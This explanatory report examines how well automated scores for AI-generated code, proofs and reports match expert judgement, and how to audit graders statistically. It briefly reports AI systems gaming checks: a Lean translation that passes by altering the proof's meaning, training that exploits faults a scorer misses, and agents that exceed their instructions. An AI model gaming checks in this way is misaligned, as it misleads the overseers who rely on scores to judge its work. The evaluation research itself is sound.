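# How well automated scores for AI-generated solutions match expert judgement, and when a high score misleads

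## What automated scores measure and what experts judge

AI systems now write code changes, mathematical proofs, research reports and other long pieces of work, and people need to know how good that work is. The most trusted way to find out is to ask an expert in the field. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls expert grading the gold standard, but expensive and time-consuming. Most generated solutions therefore get their score from an automated scorer, meaning any procedure that scores a solution without a human, such as a set of tests, a comparison with a known answer, a formal proof checker, or another AI model. An automated score is useful to the extent that it predicts an expert's verdict.

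A patch can pass an automated test and still have a flaw that an expert would object to. One task in FrontierCode, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition published in June 2026, concerns a C++ project called jsonschema, which printed warnings from many places in its code. The instructions asked for one helper function, LOG_WARNING(), that would send every warning to standard error, the channel programs use for messages to the operator. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the helper and wrote the remaining lines straight to standard error. The operator reads the same text either way, so a test that compares printed output gives the same result for this patch and the one the maintainer wanted. The maintainer would still send the patch back, because if somebody later changes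 where LOG_WARNING() writes, only the first line of each such warning will move.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a similar patch from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its *Research Update* (2025). The task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji and other compound characters. The code passed all 26 of the project's human-written test cases, and METR's reviewer judged that its core worked the same way as the human version. But it was not fit to merge into the project because it ignored a counting function that the library already had, lacked adequate tests and documentation of its own, and broke formatting rules. The reviewer estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. In both cases the code behaved correctly, so more tests of behaviour would not have helped.

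### Four kinds of automated scorer

Tests run a solution and compare its behaviour with what the task's author expected. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real issues from Python projects, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the existing ones, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Tests can also inspect the state an AI system leaves behind. For example, if a system reports that it has booked a flight, a test can look for the reservation in the database.

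Tests check behaviour only on the inputs that somebody thought to try. In another of METR's cases, the AI-written version of a looping function returned the input array where the human version returned nothing, and skipped missing elements where the human version did not. None of the six tests covered either difference, and the reviewer could not tell from the instructions which behaviour was correct. Tests can also require something that the task never mentioned. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found this problem in cases where the instructions could call for a script without naming a location, while the tests checked for the file in one particular place.

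Answer matching compares a final answer with a reference solution that the graders hold to be correct. Equivalent forms are hard to recognise. "All real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" are the same answer, but a comparison of character strings would treat them as different. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to extract each final answer and judge whether it matched. On 800 solutions to olympiad problems by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the grading model's verdicts differed from those of human graders on nine.

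Automated answer matching almost always judges correctly whether a final answer is right, but a solver who guesses the answer or reaches it by a bad argument gets the same score. In 2025 tests, GPT-5 got 65.6% of the short-answer problems right, but earned only 20.0% of the available points when experts graded its full proofs on a more advanced set. Because the second set was harder, poor reasoning behind correct answers can explain only part of the gap, and these figures do not show how much.

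A formal proof checker verifies that every step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from the rules of that language. The best-known is Lean, which relies on a small trusted program called the kernel to check proofs. Kernels can have bugs, and De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Lean's developers published two accounts of such bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency, so the risk of error inside the checker is very small. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a bug in one kernel will probably not recur in another. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians ran it through the verified kernel, which Breitner had just created.

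A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from its axioms. It doesn't establish that the statement means what readers take it to mean, or that an accompanying prose paper is sound. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but a month later nobody had run those tests systematically. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine AI translation of written proofs into Lean. A translation usually counts as successful if Lean accepts it with no gaps and no extra axioms, but an AI system can achieve this by changing the meaning. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations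 of fluid flow, so that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. Their objection concerns the written argument and gives no reason to think the formal theorem is false.

The last kind, the model-based grader, is a language model that reads a solution and returns a score, guided by a prompt and often by a rubric or a reference solution. It can assess any quality that someone can describe in words, such as readability or the force of an argument, which is why FrontierCode uses one for code quality. Its criterion is also the hardest to determine. One can read a test suite's criterion in its code, but a rubric gives only the intended criterion, so one has to compare the grader's scores with expert judgement to find out how closely it follows the rubric. A proof grader that Luong and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct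 proofs for being unconventional. Model-based graders also have their own biases, and their scores can change from one run to the next.

### The wider criterion

A maintainer who reviews a patch asks more than whether it works. Lu and colleagues list the other questions: whether the patch breaks anything, meets the project's build and style checks, includes tests that check the intended behaviour, leaves unrelated files alone, and is readable to the people who will maintain it. FrontierCode tries to score all of this. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes its method as held-out tests plus a rubric that maintainers wrote. An ordinary test suite covers only whether the patch works and whether it breaks anything, so even a suite that judges both without error can be a poor substitute for a maintainer's review.

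Mathematics gives the clearest example, because a proof checker so rarely errs about whether a formal proof is valid. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled a question open since 1947. The paper, which Alpöge wrote using Claude, ran to nearly 100 pages. *Transformation*, Kakaes's dispatch on AI and mathematics for *Quanta*, quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". A researcher at OpenAI then proved a version of the statement formally. Abouzaid said that this was making mathematicians confident of the result, but that the work of digesting the proof and connecting it to the formal one had only begun.

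DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against OpenAI's October release. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after reading, criticising, generalising and absorbing its proof, and that mechanical checking replaces none of that. This looks too strong as a description of belief, since according to Abouzaid the formal proof was raising confidence before anyone had absorbed the argument. It is more convincing as a description of how mathematicians come to understand a theorem. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem holds can do better with the checker than with most experts, but the checker gives a journal editor little help in deciding whether the paper is ready to print.

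An expert's verdict can also depend on things other than the work itself. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked respondents how willing they were to accept, without asking for further explanation, code revisions that had passed a project's automated checks. For every type of change, more respondents rated the AI-generated revision below the human one than above it. For refactors, which rewrite code without altering its behaviour, 146 rated the AI-generated revision lower and 21 rated it higher. Some of that caution may be sensible, but no scorer that examines only the code could reproduce it. Anyone comparing a scorer with experts therefore needs to establish first which question the experts are answering.

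### Counting the disagreements

Once experts have a fixed yes-or-no question to answer, every solution falls into one of four cells. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 solutions and experts would accept 400.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 360 | 60 (false passes) | 420 |
| Scorer fails | 40 (false fails) | 540 | 580 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

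A false pass is a solution that the automated scorer accepts and experts reject. A false fail is one that the scorer rejects and experts accept. Sensitivity is the share of expert-accepted solutions that the scorer accepts, here 360 of 400, or 90%. Specificity is the share of expert-rejected solutions that the scorer rejects, here 540 of 600, also 90%. The base rate is the share of all solutions that experts would accept, here 40%. The answer matcher of Luong and colleagues had one false pass and eight false fails among 800 solutions, so its sensitivity was 98.5% and its specificity 99.6%, with a base rate of about 66%.

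Sensitivity and specificity describe how often the scorer agrees with experts on solutions they would accept and on those they would reject. Someone holding a solution that has passed wants to know how likely an expert is to accept it, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all solutions that experts would accept. In the table, one pass in seven is false. On a harder set of tasks, where experts would accept only 100 solutions in 1,000, the same scorer with the same sensitivity and specificity would pass 90 good solutions and 90 bad ones, so half its passes would be false.

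The 900 solutions on which scorer and experts agree need no work beyond running the scorer. The 60 false passes do the most harm to someone who ships the work, because either the fault goes out with the product or somebody has to find and repair it. METR estimated that code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed its tests needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original maintainers had needed for the whole job. That is a rough figure from four patches, but at that rate the false passes in the table would take 26 hours to repair. For someone training a model, each false pass rewards a fault. Someone choosing between systems sees a score that is somewhat too high, which does harm only if the same error raises rival systems' scores less.

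False fails are harder to notice because few people look again at rejected work. The person shipping the solutions discards 40 usable ones and pays for new attempts. In training, a false fail discourages a valid approach, probably an unusual one. Anyone choosing a system by score will underrate one that favours such approaches. Anthropic gives the example of a simulated airline-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, got a better result for the customer. The airline might disagree, so whether this counts as a false fail depends on whose expert judges it.

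### Four uses of a score

A scorer that makes these errors can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

Ranking systems is the least demanding use of an automated scorer, because only the order of the average scores has to be right. The scorer can be far too harsh, as long as it is equally harsh to every system. Across 14 public models, the average grades from the proof grader of Luong and colleagues had a correlation with experts' average grades of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. But errors that differ between systems can make the ranking wrong. The system in the table has a true acceptance rate of 40% and a score of 42%. If a rival had a true rate of 36%, but its bad solutions looked more plausible and the scorer's specificity on them dropped to 80%, the rival would score about 45% and rank higher.

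Reporting a level, such as "this system solves 42% of such tasks", needs the number itself to be right. The expected score follows from the quantities above:

pass rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

If an automated scorer passes 90% of correct solutions and fails 90% of incorrect ones, true success rates of 10%, 40% and 80% become scores of 18%, 42% and 74%. The ranking stays the same, but the weak system looks nearly twice as good as it is and the strong one loses six points. The middle score is almost right only because false passes and false fails nearly cancel. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), in which maintainers reviewed test-passing code, similarly concludes that benchmarks can still help to compare models, but that a pass rate is a poor guide to how often the work would succeed in practice.

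Errors that cancel out in an average still matter to somebody deciding whether to accept a single solution. That person needs most of the solutions that pass to be good, given how common good solutions are in the work being judged. In practice this requires high specificity, meaning that bad solutions rarely pass, especially on hard tasks where most attempts fail. Accurate averages don't guarantee this. Luong and colleagues averaged their proof grader's scores over 30 problems at a time, which smooths out errors on single proofs, and they recommend using the grader alongside human verification for individual grades.

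Training is the most demanding use of an automated scorer, because it changes the solutions a model produces, and the scorer has to agree with experts on solutions that nobody has seen yet. A check against experts covers only what the model produces at the time. Training then favours whatever scores well, including any fault the scorer misses, so a kind of false pass that was rare during the check can become common. METR warned in 2025 that pushing up scores that leave out part of what people care about may make such exploitation worse without making models correspondingly more useful.

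## Collecting expert scores to compare against

Estimating a scorer's sensitivity and specificity requires expert verdicts on some of the solutions it has scored. These solutions, chosen by a rule stated in advance, make up the audit sample. The estimates can change a great deal if the sample is chosen carelessly or if reviewers get a hint of the scorer's results.

### Choosing the sample

Estimating sensitivity requires expert reviews of solutions that failed as well as those that passed, though many people would review only the passes because those are the ones somebody means to use. Consider again the 1,000 solutions, of which the scorer passed 420 and failed 580. Suppose experts review 60 of the passes and accept 51, or 85%, so about 357 of the 420 passes are good. Sensitivity also depends on how many of the fails are good, which nobody has checked. It could be anywhere from 38%, if all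 580 are good, to 100%, if none are. Reviewing the other 360 passes would hardly narrow that range.

Suppose experts also review 60 randomly drawn fails and accept four. Each reviewed pass stands for seven passes (420 ÷ 60) and each reviewed fail for about 9.67 fails (580 ÷ 60).

| Score band | Solutions | Reviewed | Accepted | Weight | Estimated good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 420 | 60 | 51 | 7.00 | 357 |
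| Fail | 580 | 60 | 4 | 9.67 | 39 |

Weighted sensitivity is 357 ÷ (357 + 39), or about 90%. Forgetting the weights would give 51 ÷ 55, or 93%, and would lower specificity from 90% to 86%.

The error is small here because experts reviewed similar shares of both bands. Medical researchers, who call the problem verification bias, often face much more lopsided samples. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example of a cancer scan in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with normal scans do. Calculated from the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. Weighting the results to correct for the unequal biopsy rates changes these figures to 57% and 91%.

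Weights cannot make up for a shortage of cases. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies would raise the weighted sensitivity from 77% to 87%. The audit above has the same weakness, because its sensitivity depends on four accepted fails. A 95% confidence interval for four in 60 runs from about 2% to 16%, which by itself allows a sensitivity from 79% to 97%. Extra expert time should therefore go to the fails if the goal is to estimate sensitivity. Weighting also assumes that reviewers drew at random within each band, and it cannot correct the estimate if they picked the fails that looked promising.

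When a scorer gives more than a pass or a fail, cases for expert review can be drawn from more score bands. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checks three model-based graders that look for AI agents exceeding their instructions. The check used four positive, three negative and three borderline verdicts from each grader, and weighted the results by the size of each group. The reviewer agreed with one grader on seven of ten cases, but after weighting, only 55% of its positive verdicts held up. The paper acknowledges that ten cases can reveal a badly wrong grader but little more.

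### Writing the rubric

The rubric determines what question reviewers answer, such as whether a patch works or whether a maintainer should merge it. Its author should finish it before seeing the results and try it on practice cases. *Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) compared answers by three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B) to 157 tasks in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. The rubrics listed the information each answer needed and were written before any model answered. Two reviewers then scored 30 practice responses separately and agreed almost completely.

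If experts apply the same rubric as the automated grader, any fault in it, such as a missing criterion, will affect both sets of scores. The two can then agree perfectly about work that no expert would accept. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in a benchmark of business-school cases. Three trained annotators each wrote their own rubric and graded the responses with it before seeing the automated rubric or score. This takes more work, but it tests the rubric as well as the grader. An easier safeguard is to have experts score the listed criteria and also say whether they would accept the work as a whole.

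### Hiding the source and the score

Reviewers should not know who or what produced a solution. The survey on code revisions showed that many people trust the same kind of change less when they know an AI wrote it. In *IMProofBench*, a set of research-level proof problems, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) labelled each model's answer with a random letter and revealed the models' names only after a grader had graded every answer to that question.

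Removing names may not stop experts from recognising who or what wrote a solution. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, used unlabelled files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok, so experts could still have guessed the source. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), which used the Thai bar examination, hid the source more thoroughly. The researchers copied answers from eight models into the booklets that 42 human candidates used, shuffled them all together, and did not tell the examiners that any candidate was a machine.

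Hiding the automated score matters at least as much. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with labels suggested by a model and others without. The researchers treated the labels chosen by at least three of five workers as correct and scored GPT-4 against them using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed and wrongly added labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

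Suggestions also made the workers agree with each other more. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the labels were already highlighted on screen. High agreement among reviewers who have seen the automated score is therefore no evidence that the score is right. The experiment used crowdworkers on a subjective task, so it doesn't show whether experts would be less influenced. But hiding the score is easy, so there is little reason to let experts see it before they give their own.

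### Independent scores and abstentions

At least two experts should score the same solution without seeing each other's verdicts. With only one reviewer, nobody can separate that person's habits from the scoring standard. Scoring a random part of the sample this way is enough to estimate how much the experts differ.

Benchmarks differ in how they use scores from a problem's author. In *BenGER*, by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, each of 45 solutions got three blind reviews and a fourth from the person who had written the task. The agreement figures exclude the fourth review because that person knew the intended solution. IMProofBench makes the problem's author the main grader. Its organisers found that second graders sometimes marked a proof wrong because they did not know that a result it cited exists and applies. Authors know their own problem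 best, but they may be quicker to accept the approach they had in mind. Reporting separate scores from an author and an outsider would show how much authorship affects the grading.

Experts also need a way to say that they cannot decide. A forced guess looks like a verdict and adds noise that nobody can later remove. IMProofBench offers "Not Sure" on its yes-or-no questions, and the audit of overeager agents had a "can't tell" option. Analysts should then report how much the abstentions could change the result. Suppose experts accept four of the 60 reviewed fails, reject 51 and abstain on five. Sensitivity is 90% if the abstentions count as rejections, 89% if they are dropped and 80% if they count as acceptances. If that range is too wide to be useful, the five solutions should go to someone with more specialised knowledge.

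### Adjudicating disputes

When two reviewers disagree, a third can read the solution and both sets of reasons, then decide. Reopening an expert's verdict because the automated scorer disagreed is riskier, as the Bengali and English study illustrates.

Roy used GPT-5.4 as the grader and required it to match human reviewers on every safety check before it could score the real responses. On the first attempt it matched 25 of 30. A reviewer rechecked seven disputed verdicts and upheld the human score in all seven. The grader's instructions had gaps, such as no definition of when an error is serious enough to count. After Roy filled the gaps, the grader matched the reviewer on 95 of 99 safety checks in a fresh set. The reviewer rescored all eight disagreements in this set, including some on other criteria, and changed six of the human scores, all toward the grader's. Agreement on the safety checks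 rose to 99 of 99, and the grader qualified.

In Roy's second look, the reviewer did not see the grader's scores and did not know which cases were in dispute, because Roy had mixed in 12 others on which reviewer and grader had agreed. None of the scores on those 12 changed, so the six changes to disputed scores were probably corrections. But when only disputes can lead to changes, agreement is almost certain to rise. A mistake shared by the reviewer and the grader would have stayed in the reference scores, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake twice looks consistent. Roy therefore reports 95 of 99 as the uncorrected result. That is the figure to use when judging the grader, though the corrected reference scores may well be better for other purposes.

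A fairer procedure would send a different expert both the disputed cases and a random share of the agreed ones, then weight the changes as in any other audit. The original scores should stay on file either way.

### How much experts disagree

Schmitt and colleagues measured disagreement by having several mathematicians grade answers to 43 of the IMProofBench questions, which gave 144 pairs of scores on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). The two scores were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%, but two graders who picked scores at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time. One point is also the difference between major progress and a complete solution, and the benchmark's best result, complete solutions to 49% of the problems by GPT-5.4, depends on that distinction. Graders agreed much more often on whether the final result was correct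 (93.7%) than on whether the logic was faulty (66.7%).

*GDPval* compared how well an automated grader agreed with experts to how well experts agreed with each other. Experts looked at a human's and a model's work on the same task and chose the better one or declared a tie. OpenAI then built a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same choice. Each pair of verdicts was scored 1 if they matched, 0.5 if only one was a tie, and 0 if they were opposite. Agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

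The five-point gap understates how far the grader falls short of experts, because two graders choosing at random between the two pieces of work would agree half the time. Above that baseline, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that experts did. The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably, and agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. The comparison dates from October 2025 and covered models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

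Experts disagree less when the question is narrower. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, applied the *GDPval* measure to single pass-or-fail criteria. Human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and with the automated grader 96.2% of the time. The paper describes the grader's rate as 96.4% of the human level, but the same figures mean that the grader disagreed with a human 19 times as often as another human did. Training reviewers together has a limited effect on broad questions. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution reached only moderate agreement after several rounds of practice.

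### The limit on correlation

Disagreement among experts limits how well any scorer can correlate with them. Suppose every score is the sum of a stable part, which would stay the same if the scoring were repeated, and a random error. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from the stable part. One can estimate it by having two interchangeable experts score the same solutions and correlating their scores. Automated scores have a reliability too, since a model-based grader may score the same solution differently on two runs.

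If the experts' errors are independent of the scorer's, they add to the spread of each set of scores but not to what the two sets have in common. It follows that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(expert reliability × scorer reliability)

The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation is at most the square root of the product of the expert and scorer reliabilities. Statisticians call this attenuation, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses it to set a ceiling for models that predict human ratings of images. With an expert reliability of 0.60 and a scorer reliability of 0.95, the ceiling is √0.57, or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then be close to the ceiling, although it looks mediocre on its own.

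Averaging scores from more experts raises the highest possible correlation between the automated and expert scores. If one expert's scores have reliability r, the average of k such experts' scores has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.60, averaging two experts' scores raises the reliability to 0.75 and the highest possible correlation to 0.84. Averaging three raises them to 0.82 and 0.88.

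The ceiling for an automated scorer can be higher than the correlation between two experts. In the example, two experts would correlate at 0.60 with each other, while an ideal scorer would correlate at 0.75 with either of them because it is more consistent. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) finds that a grader matched the average of three human ratings better than the humans matched one another, and gives averaging as the likely reason. A claim that a grader beats human agreement therefore means little unless someone has also compared a single expert with the same average. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken-language tests, made this comparison with 80 raters. The theoretical ceiling against their consensus on fluency was 0.99, but a single trained rater reached about 0.62.

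The formula is better for setting expectations than for correcting results. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true one, but the estimate is nearly worthless when reliability is low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of graders that rate AI's usefulness in different occupations, estimated the reliability of its averaged human ratings at 0.093, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. Assuming a perfectly reliable grader, the correction would turn an observed correlation of 0.25 into 0.82. The audit treats its ceiling as context that depends on assumptions. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes making no correction when the data cannot distinguish the reliability from zero. The formula also assumes that the experts' errors are independent of the grader's. If both rely on the same faulty reference solution, their errors coincide, and the observed correlation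 can exceed the ceiling.

### When disagreement is more than noise

The formula treats disagreement between experts as random error, but the Thai bar-exam study shows that this can be wrong. Three examiners and three models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) graded the same 15 answers using the same official rules and reference solutions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models. The models' higher agreement does not by itself show that they grade better.

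Nearly all of the difference came from three answers to one question. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The grading rules did not specify whether such reasoning is good (7 or 8 points) or unusable (at most 1 point). One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The three models gave them 5.5 to 7. On the other 12 answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 26 models in total, and none consistently graded the three answers as the strict examiner had. With only 15 answers, the coefficients are very uncertain, but the scores clearly show the cause of the split.

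The models' agreement shows that they apply the rules in the same way, but that way may be wrong. Averaging more models would only hide the strict examiner's view further. Choosing the grader that best matches the examiners' average would also hide it, because two of the three examiners were lenient. The people who set the examination would learn more from the examiners' disagreement, because it shows them a rule they need to write.

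### Experts as standard and as instrument

Expert scores can reasonably be treated as noisy measurements, just like automated scores. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged. If experts vary this much, an automated grader that disagrees with one expert may be right, as GPT-5.4 probably was on the six scores that Roy's reviewer changed.

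But if expert scores are treated as just one measurement among several, it becomes unclear what is being measured. For some questions, the expert's decision is itself the right answer, as when a maintainer decides whether to merge a patch, so no scorer can be more accurate than the expert. And if a grader's own scores count towards the reference scores it is compared against, it will appear more accurate than it is.

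The more defensible position is that experts collectively define the standard, while any single expert's score is a fallible measurement of it. How to handle a disagreement then depends on its cause. A mathematician who rejects a proof because they wrongly think a cited theorem doesn't exist has made a factual mistake, which anyone can correct by producing the theorem, even if a model pointed out the mistake. The strict Thai examiner made no such mistake, so the reference data should keep both readings. An expert's score should change only for a reason that another expert would accept without knowing what the grader had said.

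## Measuring agreement on single solutions and on whole systems

At least eight coefficients are in common use for summarising how well automated scores match experts' scores on the audit sample, and a scorer can look excellent on one and useless on another. The right coefficient depends on what the score is for and on whether the comparison covers individual solutions (solution-level agreement) or the average scores of whole AI systems (system-level agreement).

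### Accept or reject

Percent agreement is the share of solutions on which the scorer and the experts give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even for a scorer that gives every solution the same verdict. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested graders on proofs of which about 30% deserved a pass. A grader that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed with the human graders 71.5% of the time.

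Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the grader and the expert would match if each accepted as many solutions as they actually did but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance, so the grader that fails everything gets 0. The next table compares two sets of 1,000 solutions with the same percent agreement.

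| | Half acceptable | 90% acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 420 | 820 |
| Both reject | 420 | 20 |
| False passes | 80 | 80 |
| False fails | 80 | 80 |
| Agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

In the second set, the scorer and the experts each accept 90% of solutions. By chance, they would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. This low value points to a real weakness in the scorer, which accepts 80 of the 100 bad solutions. Its specificity is 20%, compared with 84% in the first set.

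Kappa can also fall when the scorer has not changed. The scorer from the first section, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, has a kappa of 0.80 when half the solutions are acceptable, 0.59 when 10% are, and 0.24 when 2% are. The fall reflects the larger share of false passes at low base rates, but it means that comparing kappas from an easy benchmark and a hard one cannot show which scorer is better. Sensitivity and specificity do not have this problem. People who want a single figure can average the two to get balanced accuracy, which is 84% for the first set in the table and 56% for the second.

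All of these figures also depend on the pass mark. When *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) lowered the pass mark for proofs from 7 points out of 7 to 6, balanced accuracy changed for most of the models it tested as graders.

Percent agreement and kappa can diverge widely in practice. Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, asked people and five language models to rate whether the parts of 70 AI-written summaries of staff surveys fitted together, using three categories. The models agreed with the human ratings 76% to 79% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.34 to 0.44. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for the lowest agreement, at 76%, but had the highest kappa. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% for Claude 2.1, which agreed with people more often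 but had a lower kappa. Both figures are well above the 33% expected if both raters had used the three categories equally often, so most of the ratings must have fallen into one category.

### Scores on a scale

When solutions are graded on a points scale, a measure of agreement should treat a scorer's small errors as less serious than its large ones. A scorer can also go wrong in more ways than when it only marks solutions right or wrong. Suppose experts grade 100 proofs from 0 to 7, giving 20 proofs each of the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an automated scorer gives every proof exactly 2 points more than the experts did.

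| Coefficient | What it is | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of identical scores | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the difference, ignoring its direction | 2 points |
| Mean signed error | Average of scorer minus expert | +2 points |
| Pearson correlation | Covariance ÷ product of the two standard deviations | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1.00 |
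| Quadratic weighted kappa | Squared error compared with random pairing | 0.50 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | Share of variance due to the solutions | 0.50 |

This scorer's results correlate perfectly with the experts' scores, but it gets every score wrong. If the pass mark is 6 points, it passes 40 proofs and the experts pass none.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line. Adding a constant to every automated score, or halving every one, doesn't change it. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores, so a curved relationship doesn't lower it either, as long as one score rises with the other. Both measures are suitable when the automated score will only be used for ranking, but they can't show whether an average of 4.2 points matches what experts would give.

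Mean signed error shows whether a scorer is lenient or severe overall, which matters most to someone reporting score levels. However, it can hide errors that cancel out. A scorer that is 2 points too high on half the solutions and 2 points too low on the rest has a mean signed error of zero but a mean absolute error of 2.

Quadratic weighted kappa combines order, level and size of error:

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between paired scores ÷ mean squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

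In the example, the paired scores always differ by 2, so their mean squared difference is 4. Random pairing would give 8, so the agreement is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50. Squaring makes a 3-point error count nine times as much as a 1-point error, whereas linear weights would make it count three times as much.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, reaches almost the same value by another route. It divides the variance in the scores into a part due to differences between solutions, a part due to one rater scoring higher than another, and a remainder. For n solutions and k raters, the version for absolute agreement is

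ICC = (S − E) ÷ (S + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

where S, R and E are the mean squares for solutions, raters and the remainder from an analysis of variance. In the example E is zero, S is 4.04 and R is 200, which gives 0.50. Another version, for consistency, leaves out the difference between raters and would give 1.00, so a published ICC means little unless its authors name the version.

Weighted kappa and the ICC depend on how much the solutions vary in quality. If the same scorer adds 2 points to every proof, but half the proofs deserve 0 and half deserve 5, both coefficients rise to about 0.76. If half deserve 3 and half deserve 4, they fall to 0.11. The error is 2 points on every proof in both cases, but it lowers the coefficients more when the proofs differ by only one point.

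Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this effect in real scores. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average student and model scores differed by 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended chat questions, and by 10.2% on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are. Yet the ICC was only 0.52 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.91 on STS-B. The models' scores on MT-Bench were close to the students' but didn't reflect much of the difference between answers. Such scores could be good enough for reporting an average, but not for choosing the better of two answers.

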